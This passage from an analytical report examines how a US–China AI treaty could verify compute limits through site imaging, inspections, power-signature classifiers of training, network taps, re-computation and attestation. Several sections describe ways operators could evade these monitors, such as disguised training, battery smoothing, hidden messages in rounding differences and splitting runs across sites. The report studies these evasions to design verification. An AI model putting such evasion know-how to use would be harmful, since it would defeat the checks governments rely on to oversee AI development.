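A list of sites would be more useful for a treaty than a figure for total computing power. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* describes a national platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities, so the Chinese government may already have much of such a list. The United States publishes no official total for AI computing power. Private companies own most of its AI infrastructure, so the government would have to collect the information from them.

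### What images cannot show

Dual use makes the search harder because the visible equipment supports any kind of computing. A cloud data centre that runs websites for shops and banks needs a substation, generators and cooling, just as an AI data centre does. Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI calculates that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. An inspector who looked only for obvious fans would miss it.

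A data centre can also take over a large power supply that was built for something else. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The factory's grid connection was evidence that the site could use a lot of electricity, but not of whether it would run machine tools or AI chips.

Once a data centre opens, optical images show little more than changes in equipment and cars in the car park. Thermal images can show whether it is running. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling equipment was in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the unit was not yet operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises similar monitoring from orbit. Both companies sell these services. Neither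 example shows that thermal images can distinguish a forbidden training run from heavy customer use.

Images work best when the rule concerns something visible. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but an aerial survey in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Images like these would be nearly all the verification needed for a treaty that limited the number of turbines, but a ban on large training runs has no similar visible object to count.

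Analysts often cannot tell who is using the computers. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but calls its view that Google DeepMind uses them "speculative". When AI companies rent their chips, the agreement for a particular site is often secret.

### Inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies

Suspicions based on images need to be followed up. In a challenge inspection, one party demands access at short notice to a site it suspects. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. These inspections seem well suited to undeclared clusters, because inspectors would initially need to establish only whether a building contained AI chips and how many, which they could do without seeing any programs or data. The hardware would also be hard to remove quickly, since 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers that typically weigh more than 100 kilograms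 each.

It is difficult to get governments to request these inspections and accept them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection in another member's territory, but no member did so in its first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation will be embarrassed if it is wrong, and may reveal how it got its information if it is right. The accused government can also refuse the inspection. In 1993 the IAEA, which had received American satellite images, asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments could infer that it was hiding something, but it still went on to build nuclear weapons.

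Informants can reveal a site's purpose, which images do not show. In 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified the secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following year. Five of the eight AI proposals include protection for whistleblowers. But small sites employ fewer people who might talk, and dual use limits what some of them know. A technician who replaces faulty servers would do the same work in a lawful data centre and might never learn that a forbidden run was under way. The researchers who designed the model would know, so their testimony would be much more valuable.

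Intelligence agencies might intercept communications about a project, but probably not the training run itself, because most of the data the chips exchange stays on the cluster's internal network, inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, including one underground, but that their range is too short for a wide search. It is hard to judge from public information how much agencies could find by combining all these sources. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could completely rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000.

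If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for clusters that already existed when the agreement began. Analysts could look for those in archived satellite images taken during construction, when the sites were easiest to recognise.

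## Telling training from civilian work inside a known data centre

Inspectors can have a list of data centres, a count of the chips in each, and the host government's admission that the chips are there, and still not know whether those chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They could ask to read the programs, but these are what the owner most wants to protect. Workload classification tries to avoid this problem by inferring the type of job from outside signals, such as how much electricity the chips use from moment to moment.

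Until mid-2026 there was little evidence of how well training could be told from civilian work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the field in April and found classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when users were not trying to hide it. But nobody had systematically tested them against users who were trying to hide it, and no study had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Four studies between June and November began to fill these gaps.

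### The rhythm of a training run

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text forward through the model to get its predictions, work backward through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors, and then update the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as reading it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator cannot hide this difference, because they can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but cannot train without it. This is true for a given number of tokens, but an inspector who doesn't know that number could mistake a training run for inference serving many customers.

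The parts of a training step also load a chip differently. The forward and backward passes keep its arithmetic circuits busy, while the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip draws less current. In a large run, the chips must pool their proposed adjustments before any can continue, so they all wait for the slowest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published measurements in which power falls by about 30 per cent during this exchange. The cycle repeats roughly once a second, and because the chips are synchronised, the power use of the whole building rises and falls with them.

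A chatbot's work is less regular than training. The chips first process all the tokens in a customer's prompt together, in a short burst of heavy calculation. They then generate the answer one token at a time, repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory. A server handles many requests at once and adds or drops some at every step, so the pattern of work keeps changing. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips that share it also exchange data, but they have no parameter adjustments to combine.

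Non-AI jobs follow no common pattern. Cryptocurrency mining is steady and needs almost no traffic between chips, while a climate simulation may run for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals, much as training does. Ansari therefore thinks power use alone is not enough to tell training from other heavy scientific computing.

Averages don't reliably distinguish training from other AI work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100 and measured the ratio of calculation to memory traffic. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to track how the load changes over time.

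### Reading one chip

Nvidia's GPUs already report their power use, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second during 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs without machine learning, such as rendering, physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. (A table in the paper lists only 16 of the last group.) They made about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre chips. They used the recordings to build a random forest, a program that combines the answers of hundreds of decision trees.

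Given 30 seconds of readings, the program was right 98.2 per cent of the time about whether a chip was training. It mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. It also did well on GPU models whose data it had not learned from, which is useful because new models come out every year. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in ways that were new to the program, it still detected more than 90 per cent of the disguised training for most types of disguise, but less than half for the hardest.

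No run used more than eight chips, and the collection had no examples of servers handling many customers at once, which is probably the most common lawful use inspectors would meet. A more basic problem is that the readings pass through software that the data centre's operator controls, so the operator could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took their measurements without using the operator's software. They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second. The workloads were 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI jobs. They made ten five-second recordings of each of these 93 workloads, 930 in total.

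Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on language models it had not learned from. Always answering "training" would have scored 55 per cent, the share of recordings (510) that were of training. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one measurement in 256, so inspectors might manage with cheaper equipment. The program also faced four types of disguise that were new to it. It detected at least 99 per cent of training for three types and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional test raised detection for the fourth type to at least 98 per cent.

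The lawful work in this experiment was simpler than what a data centre does. In the inference recordings, the models processed text without generating any. The non-AI jobs were mostly small test programs that sorted numbers or multiplied matrices, and none was a complete simulation. The models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, small enough to train on one chip.

A later experiment suggests that these details matter, because an inspector who knew only the 97 per cent figure would not have expected its results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on recordings of a much smaller model running on the same type of chip. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled all of the lawful prompt-reading as training. The other version mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed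 one of three hidden training runs.

Faster measurements may also expose more than inspectors need to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its parameters and users' text. A data centre's owner might therefore object to a probe on the power cable almost as strongly as to an inspector reading the files.

### One meter for a whole site

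Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips would take a lot of work. Kimpson and his colleagues studied a simpler setup, with a single meter on the power supply of the entire site. They look for the once-a-second rhythm that a large training run produces in the site's power use.

The rhythm drifts because an overheated chip or congested network link can slow every training step for minutes or hours. The detection method therefore uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a faint tone as its pitch changes. It cuts five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for a frequency that stays strong across the pieces without shifting much from one to the next.

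All the site-wide power records in the study are simulated. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and his colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real records. They also ran tests on a single A100, including measurements of the overhead of hiding training, but the rhythm is faint there because the chip has no others to exchange results with. At the simulated site, one job, either a large training run or inference, accounted for 90 per cent of the peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

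With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. Two meter readings a second were enough, provided each reading averaged over no more than half a second. The strongest disguise hid up to 73 per cent of the windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs. In small-scale tests, the disguises that worked required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

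Detection improves over a day because weak evidence from 288 five-minute windows adds up. An honest site would set off about three false alarms in that time, while a disguised run that the method noticed in only 10 per cent of windows would set off about 29, far too many to be explained by chance.

However, the calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently, and in a real data centre the same cause might produce them all day. Further evidence would then strengthen the case against an innocent operator. Kimpson and colleagues mention several harmless sources of a steady rhythm, including servers that only read prompts, questions that a company saves up and processes in large batches, and the circuits that manage a chip's power. Training could also go undetected, because some data centres may install batteries to protect the electricity grid from its power swings, and these could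 hide the rhythm from a meter outside. Inspectors would need to put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Checking a declaration

All three methods look for signs of training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested instead recording what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and flagging anything that looks different. Inspectors would not need examples of every forbidden job or disguise, and a cheating operator would have to imitate specific lawful work, which is harder than not looking like training.

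Kimpson tested this idea on one H200 with a probe on its power supply, recording 23.4 hours in all. The program learned only from recordings of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson then hid training episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes within declared inference on a test day. The program detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a typical delay of three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training recordings across five types of disguise, although Kimpson had not adapted any of them to defeat this check.

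There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 95 per cent of that time. The declared inference caused no false alarms, but it lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than many commercial models.

An alarm from this system means the chip is doing something undeclared, but not necessarily training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. It also went off during a run that performed every step of training but discarded the updates, so no model improved. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to ask for an explanation and may turn out to be an honest mistake.

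This method would suit a building that runs a few AI models for one company, but it would be much harder to use in a cloud data centre, where banks and universities may start new programs on any day and do not want to describe them to a foreign government. The recordings must include every lawful kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how the cost grows as the list gets longer. This is another reason to put the largest clusters in separate buildings.

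The recordings must also include idle time and exclude training. When Kimpson left out idle time entirely, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle period, which inspectors would easily notice. But when he left idle time out of only the program's model of normal work and still used it to set the alarm threshold, the program missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. Training that gets into the recordings can have the same effect. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, and would sometimes have to run known training jobs to check that the alarm still works. They would also need recordings from several days, because a program that relied on a few minutes of recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same type of work on other days.

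### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if nearly all the work it monitors is permitted. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 intervals, each a short period on one chip, and 1 per cent of them contain forbidden training. A detector that is right 97 per cent of the time on both forbidden and permitted work would raise 970 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones. The 97 per cent figure is only illustrative. It comes from Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured accuracy on their own collection of recordings, more than half of which were of training, and not in a working data centre.

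| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,940 | 96,060 | 100,000 |

Only about a quarter of the alarms are true. If forbidden work made up 0.1 per cent of the intervals, there would be 97 true alarms and 2,997 false ones. If the country complied fully, as it hopefully would most of the time, all 3,000 alarms would be false. A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is realistic, since Rahman and Tajdari measured 3.06 per cent.

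Monitoring a data centre of 100,000 chips at five-second intervals would produce a table like this 12 times a minute. Nobody could investigate so many alarms, so inspectors would have to combine them. If a second check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 941 of the true alarms and 89 of the false ones, so 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms would be true.

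Independent checks are hard to get. A detector that misclassifies prompt-reading as training will probably do so again, so measuring the power a second time would not help much. Traffic between chips, or the operator's records of which customer was using them, would be a better second check.

The example also understates how easily inspectors could detect a very large run, because it treats each interval separately. A frontier training run occupies thousands of neighbouring chips for weeks. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips that set off alarms together, which would remove many false alarms without missing the run. A violation that was small or split into many pieces would be harder to detect.

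### Training that consists mostly of inference

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through difficult problems. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it often takes most of the total time.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, measured this share at 49 per cent of each step's time on one set of tasks and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning. In an experiment with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that writing took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62 per cent. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at 70 per cent of computing resources for answers of similar length and predicts that it will grow as models take on longer tasks.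 The highest shares come from *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two Cantonese-language models. In the more expensive of their two reinforcement learning stages, writing took 81 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger. None of these figures comes from a frontier developer, but they are consistent enough to suggest that the pattern is common.

The long writing phase is a problem for the detectors. A typical step for the smaller Cantonese model lasted 462 seconds, of which 373 were spent writing. A five-second recording would usually contain only inference, and even a five-minute one could. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure each training recording included a complete parameter update, and Kimpson counted a recording as training only if it did. The site-wide method searches for cycles of roughly half a second to three seconds, much shorter than these steps.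 None of the four studies reports results for reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

Reinforcement learning may still leave traces that serving ordinary customers doesn't. According to the survey, reinforcement learning uses the same software as a deployed chatbot, but in a different way. The chips that generate the answers must receive new parameters after each update, and many answers start together, with a few very long ones finishing last. Monitoring the traffic between chips for hours might reveal this pattern. However, a company processing a large batch of documents would also start many answers together, and researchers have yet to show that inspectors could reliably tell the two apart.

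Ansari warns that training and inference may become inseparable as they converge. The difficulty is legal as well as technical, because a model can become more capable by doing more inference, without further training.

### Small jobs and large ones

The agreement would allow small training runs, and on any one chip these look much like part of a large run, because the chip makes the same forward and backward passes and the same kind of update. The first section's example training run takes nine million chip-days, as much computing as 90,000 jobs that each use 100 chips for a day. Even if a detector correctly labelled every one of those jobs as training, inspectors could not tell from the labels whether they were 90,000 lawful projects or one forbidden one.

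To tell whether separate jobs were part of one training run, inspectors would need to know which chips were exchanging data and whether one job had continued from parameters saved by another. Network sensors could help show which chips were communicating, but a power meter cannot reveal what is in the saved files. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their site-wide method would also detect permitted training, and that measuring the size of a run would require other evidence, such as its total energy use.

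Total energy use is weak evidence of how much computation a data centre has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an A100 needs for a single operation varied by a factor of about 25, mainly because operations on long numbers need much more energy than operations on short ones. Inspectors therefore can't calculate the number of operations by simply dividing the total energy by a fixed amount per operation.

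The study calculates how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter might fail to rule out. The upper limit is 116 per cent of what the chip could do in the declared number format. It can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work might use a faster format. Real schedules may not reach that limit, but one that the researchers constructed hid at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit would fall to about 6 per cent.

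If the 6 per cent figure also applied to H100s, hidden work in a country with a million of them could reach about 6 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to finish the example run in two months. The real figure would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes that hidden operations use as little energy as the chip allows. But Scher and Thiergart want such a run to take more than 9,000 days.

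Classification is therefore most useful as a reason to ask questions. If a government declares that a large hall is serving customers, but the hall's power use rises and falls once a second for a week, inspectors have good reason to demand an explanation. If trusted meters show no such rhythm for months, an ordinary large training run at that site is unlikely, but a well-disguised run or a long stretch of reinforcement learning could still have taken place. Power records cannot prove that a run exceeded the threshold, or that a thousand small jobs belonged to different models. A government accused on this evidence could reply that the hall was processing documents in bulk, and inspectors would need to check the computing jobs themselves to refute that.

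## Checking declared work without exposing secrets

A government accused of hiding a training run could show that its data centre was only processing documents by letting inspectors read the documents, the program and the model's parameters. The inspectors would then learn far more than they needed to, including about any other businesses or armed forces that used the same cluster. This exposure comes from what Vaynman and Volpe call integration, and with AI it is greatest where signals from outside the data centre are no longer useful.

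### Why exposure prevents agreements

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors checking for compliance would also see things that would help an enemy in a war. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state can remove that fear by accepting inspections.

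Their mathematical model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Suppose a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given period, costs 1 unit, and is worth 100 units if it succeeds. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 units. Suppose the cheat also loses benefits worth 20 units if the project succeeds, since everyone would then know, or if it fails and the monitors notice it. If they notice a fraction *t* of failed attempts, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9*t*) × 20. This reaches 9 when *t* is about 0.39, so the monitors must be able to catch at least 39 per cent of these attempts. (The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out the model's discount on future gains.)

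Monitoring also has an upper limit. Closer monitoring usually reveals more about a state's defences, and at some point the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the agreement. If that point is at 60 per cent, the two states can settle on any level between 39 and 60 per cent, but if it is at 30 per cent, they cannot agree.

If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the upper limit would disappear. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would then always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong reason to develop confidential inspection methods for AI. But the model assumes that monitors sometimes miss cheating and never raise a false alarm, and the power-based detectors in the last section do raise false alarms.

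The upper limit on inspection depends on what other secrets are near what inspectors want to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling bombs from material that states may freely make. Production happens slowly in a few large plants, but assembly is quick and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter the places with the most secrets. A training run in a dedicated commercial data centre is like production in this respect, while one spread over mixed commercial and military sites is more like assembly.

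Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical settings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could monitor from outside. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could not reassure Washington because Saddam Hussein feared exposure (see the first section), and this contributed to the war of 2003. These arms races make up almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, argues that uncertainty about a country's domestic politics, for example after a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

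### How secrecy and doubt reinforce each other

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the trade-off can get worse over time. Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size and to allow monitoring of it. A government that fears espionage restricts what the monitors can see. The other government then cannot be sure that the first is complying, and opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which revives the fear of espionage.

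AI may speed up this process, because software that can find a hidden training run in monitoring data can also find other information there. A series of reports on the size of each job could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected government also has to consider what better software might extract from the same records years later.

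Daley's main historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a political judgement, not a scientific one, about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but it was uncertain how well it would work in practice. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly treat every conceivable way to hide a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

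However, the process can stop. In 1963 the two governments left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the rest. In the 1980s they failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles while inspections seemed too dangerous. According to Coe and Vaynman, they succeeded once the trade-off had become mild. For AI, Daley proposes "filterability", which separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. Daley thinks this would slow the process but not end it, and calls it conjecture that such a system could withstand a hostile state.

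### Fingerprints and re-runs

Confidential re-computation is meant to provide that separation. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints that a standard formula calculates from a file. One common formula produces a 256-bit fingerprint whether the file is a letter or a terabyte of parameters. Changing one character of the letter changes its whole fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same fingerprint. An operator that hands over a hash therefore commits itself to a particular file without showing it to anyone.

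The check would work as follows:

1. Devices called network taps, on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the original data.
2. The operator declares which jobs produced the traffic, and which program, model and settings each job used.
3. The inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
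4. The operator sends the corresponding data to a secure computer, which recalculates the hashes. If they match, the data are genuine.
5. The secure computer runs the job again, compares the result with the recorded one and checks whether the job was allowed. The inspectors see only the verdict.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device for the first step. By the paper's calculation, if an operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported record (1 − 0.999^3,200). The number of checks doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

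The device has to stop both sides from cheating. The inspectors rely on one set of processors and the operator on another, so neither has to trust the other's. The light carrying the hashes passes through an optical splitter on its way to the inspectors. The splitter has no electronics and gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. The device also overwrites spare fields in the traffic and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the operator cannot hide messages in the fields or the timing. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the spare fields need.

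The answers that an AI model writes can still carry hidden messages. Chips sometimes round numbers differently from one run to the next, so the check must tolerate small differences, and the operator could hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. If 200,000 GPUs each wrote 2,000 tokens a second, 40 million bits could leak every second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Software that always gives exactly the same answer would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published such software with its V4 model in April 2026.

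### What a matching result proves

A successful re-run shows that the declared job produces the recorded output, but not that the chips did nothing else. A hidden training run needs little contact with the outside world until someone removes the finished model. Cankaya and colleagues present their device as a barrier to removing the results, not to the hidden work itself. Inspectors would also have to compare the chip time the declared jobs required with the time available. As the last section explained, even this comparison could miss hidden work that used up to about 6 per cent of capacity.

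Re-computation would help inspectors catch a developer who trains a model at two sites in two halves that are each legal, which power meters cannot do. If developers have to declare the hash of the parameters each training job starts from, inspectors can see that the second job continues the first and add up the totals. A developer could alter a few parameters to change the hash, but the second job would then start from a model that no declared job had produced.

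The other problem is reinforcement learning, in which the chips mostly generate answers. An operator could describe this as processing documents, and a re-run would reproduce the answers perfectly because generating them is inference. But training would change the model's parameters, and therefore their hash, every few minutes, and a company that was only processing documents would have little reason to keep changing its model. To detect these changes, inspectors would need records from inside the cluster as well as from its outside cables. Cankaya and colleagues are working on internal taps.

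Training also takes much longer to re-run than a chatbot's answers. Suppose a developer declares a permitted run on 100,000 chips for 50 days and saves the parameters every hour, dividing the run into 1,200 intervals. A secure cluster of 1,000 identical chips would need 100 hours to repeat one interval, or 125 days to repeat 30. If a tenth of the intervals were false, those 30 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false interval. Inspectors could use a larger cluster or shorter intervals, but by the time they finished, a cheat could have copied the model and begun to use it. Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run this late provides information too late to serve as a warning.

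### Whose computer does the checking?

The secure computer would handle more secrets than any other part of the system. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the governments build, maintain and guard together. Operators would send it encrypted programs, data and parameters, and inspectors could supply secret tests. Only the results would come out. Scher and Thiergart warn that this level of security may be hard to achieve in practice, and that some of the information could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

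Both governments would also have to trust the chips in the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. To avoid having to trust the chips, Cankaya and colleagues suggest re-running the work on the same type of hardware as the operator's and controlling everything that enters or leaves.

Attestation takes its evidence from the chip that did the original work. Some processors can isolate a job from the rest of the computer, in a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement about it with a secret key. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware hashes a model's parameters at start-up and signs a record linking this hash to the hashes of the model's inputs and outputs. An inspector could compare the parameter hash with a list of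 permitted models without seeing the parameters. Somebody would first have to examine each model and program on the list, since a hash does not reveal whether a job obeys a treaty.

Nvidia already offers this type of protection on its H100 and B200 chips. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered Nvidia's feature through the interfaces customers use to run models. Earlier work cited by Ansari found that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread across several GPUs, although the company had suggested that its next generation would. Frontier training could not be attested without such support.

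Physical attacks are a more basic concern. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards trusted environments that barely slow the computer down but no longer resist someone who tampers with the hardware. That may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its building. Under a treaty, the owner of the building is the party that might cheat, so inspectors would also need seals, cameras or tamper-proof cases. China and the United States would also have to trust secret keys in each other's chips.

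A separate monitoring device could work without relying on the AI chip's own security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" beside AI chips to issue receipts for the data the chips process. Together, the receipts from many chips would describe how a finished model was made. To check a compute threshold, the devices would in principle only have to add up the operations and report whether the total was too high. It would be much harder for them to determine automatically whether a model was safe or had a military purpose.

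| Method | What goes in | What the inspector sees | Hardware to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | All traffic into and out of the site | Hashes and the times they arrive | Each side's own processors, plus optical splitters |
| Re-run in a trusted data centre | Programs, data and parameters for a sample of jobs | Whether the results match and the job was allowed | The shared computers, or a guarded perimeter around them |
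| Attestation | The job as it runs on the chip | Signed hashes of the model, inputs and outputs | The AI chip, its maker and its secret key |
| Separate device | Data that the AI chip processes | Receipts, or only a verdict | The device, which both sides must be able to examine |

### Two assessments from 2025

Two large studies from July 2025 examined how these methods could fit together. Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. They intend each layer, once complete, to be able to verify compliance by itself:

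| Layer | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Most detailed view of a chip's work | Governments may not trust suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
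| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and almost ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | A government can act alone | Hard for others to confirm the findings |

If each of the six layers missed half of all violations and they failed independently, only about 1.6 per cent of violations would escape all of them. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a whistleblower and a network tap. But the taps and sensors would probably both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, so a flaw in those clusters could defeat two layers at once.

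Baker and colleagues studied only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. They think states could eventually have confidence in this kind of verification, but expect cheats to be able to get around the chip-based layers, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The staff-based layers could provide some assurance sooner. Their summary gives no dates or costs.

Harack and colleagues think that about five years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computing verifiable (elsewhere they write "within a few years"). They think separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because companies would have to design the chips, manufacture them and replace much of the existing stock.

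Harack and colleagues are optimistic despite making difficult assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of compute more powerful, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. Their optimistic assumption is political, since they expect little progress unless governments decide to pay for the equipment and install it. They also acknowledge that many questions remain about how hard it would be to install network devices at scale, what it would cost and how long it would take.

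Cankaya and colleagues give one of the few cost estimates. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. The estimate excludes guarding the building, searching it for hidden transmitters and running the secure facility, which could easily cost more than the taps.

### What engineers have built

By late 2026 some of this equipment was being tested on server racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo compares the results using DiFR, a method that allows for small rounding differences. The company is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped, which would make it harder to hide a model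 there.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project focused on defeating such systems. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each and plans to test three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. A government-funded team at the host institute will attack the system. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the results are to be published even if the system fails. This is a good design because an outside team may try attacks that the company did not think of.

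These are the builders' own accounts, and neither reports any results. The projects show that engineers can obtain and install the parts, but not yet that the parts can stop a determined cheat. They are also small. Lucid's 16 GPUs are enough to test many attacks on a server, but a cluster of 100,000 has far more cables, faults and staff, all of which could help conceal cheating. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion.

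### Sites that neither government will open

These methods could remove much of the difficulty that dual use creates in a commercial data centre. A bank's records and a laboratory's model could stay secret while a computer checked whether any job broke the compute threshold. The bank might still object to having its data stored for later inspection, but a government could require this storage by law or move the bank's work to a smaller cluster outside the agreement.

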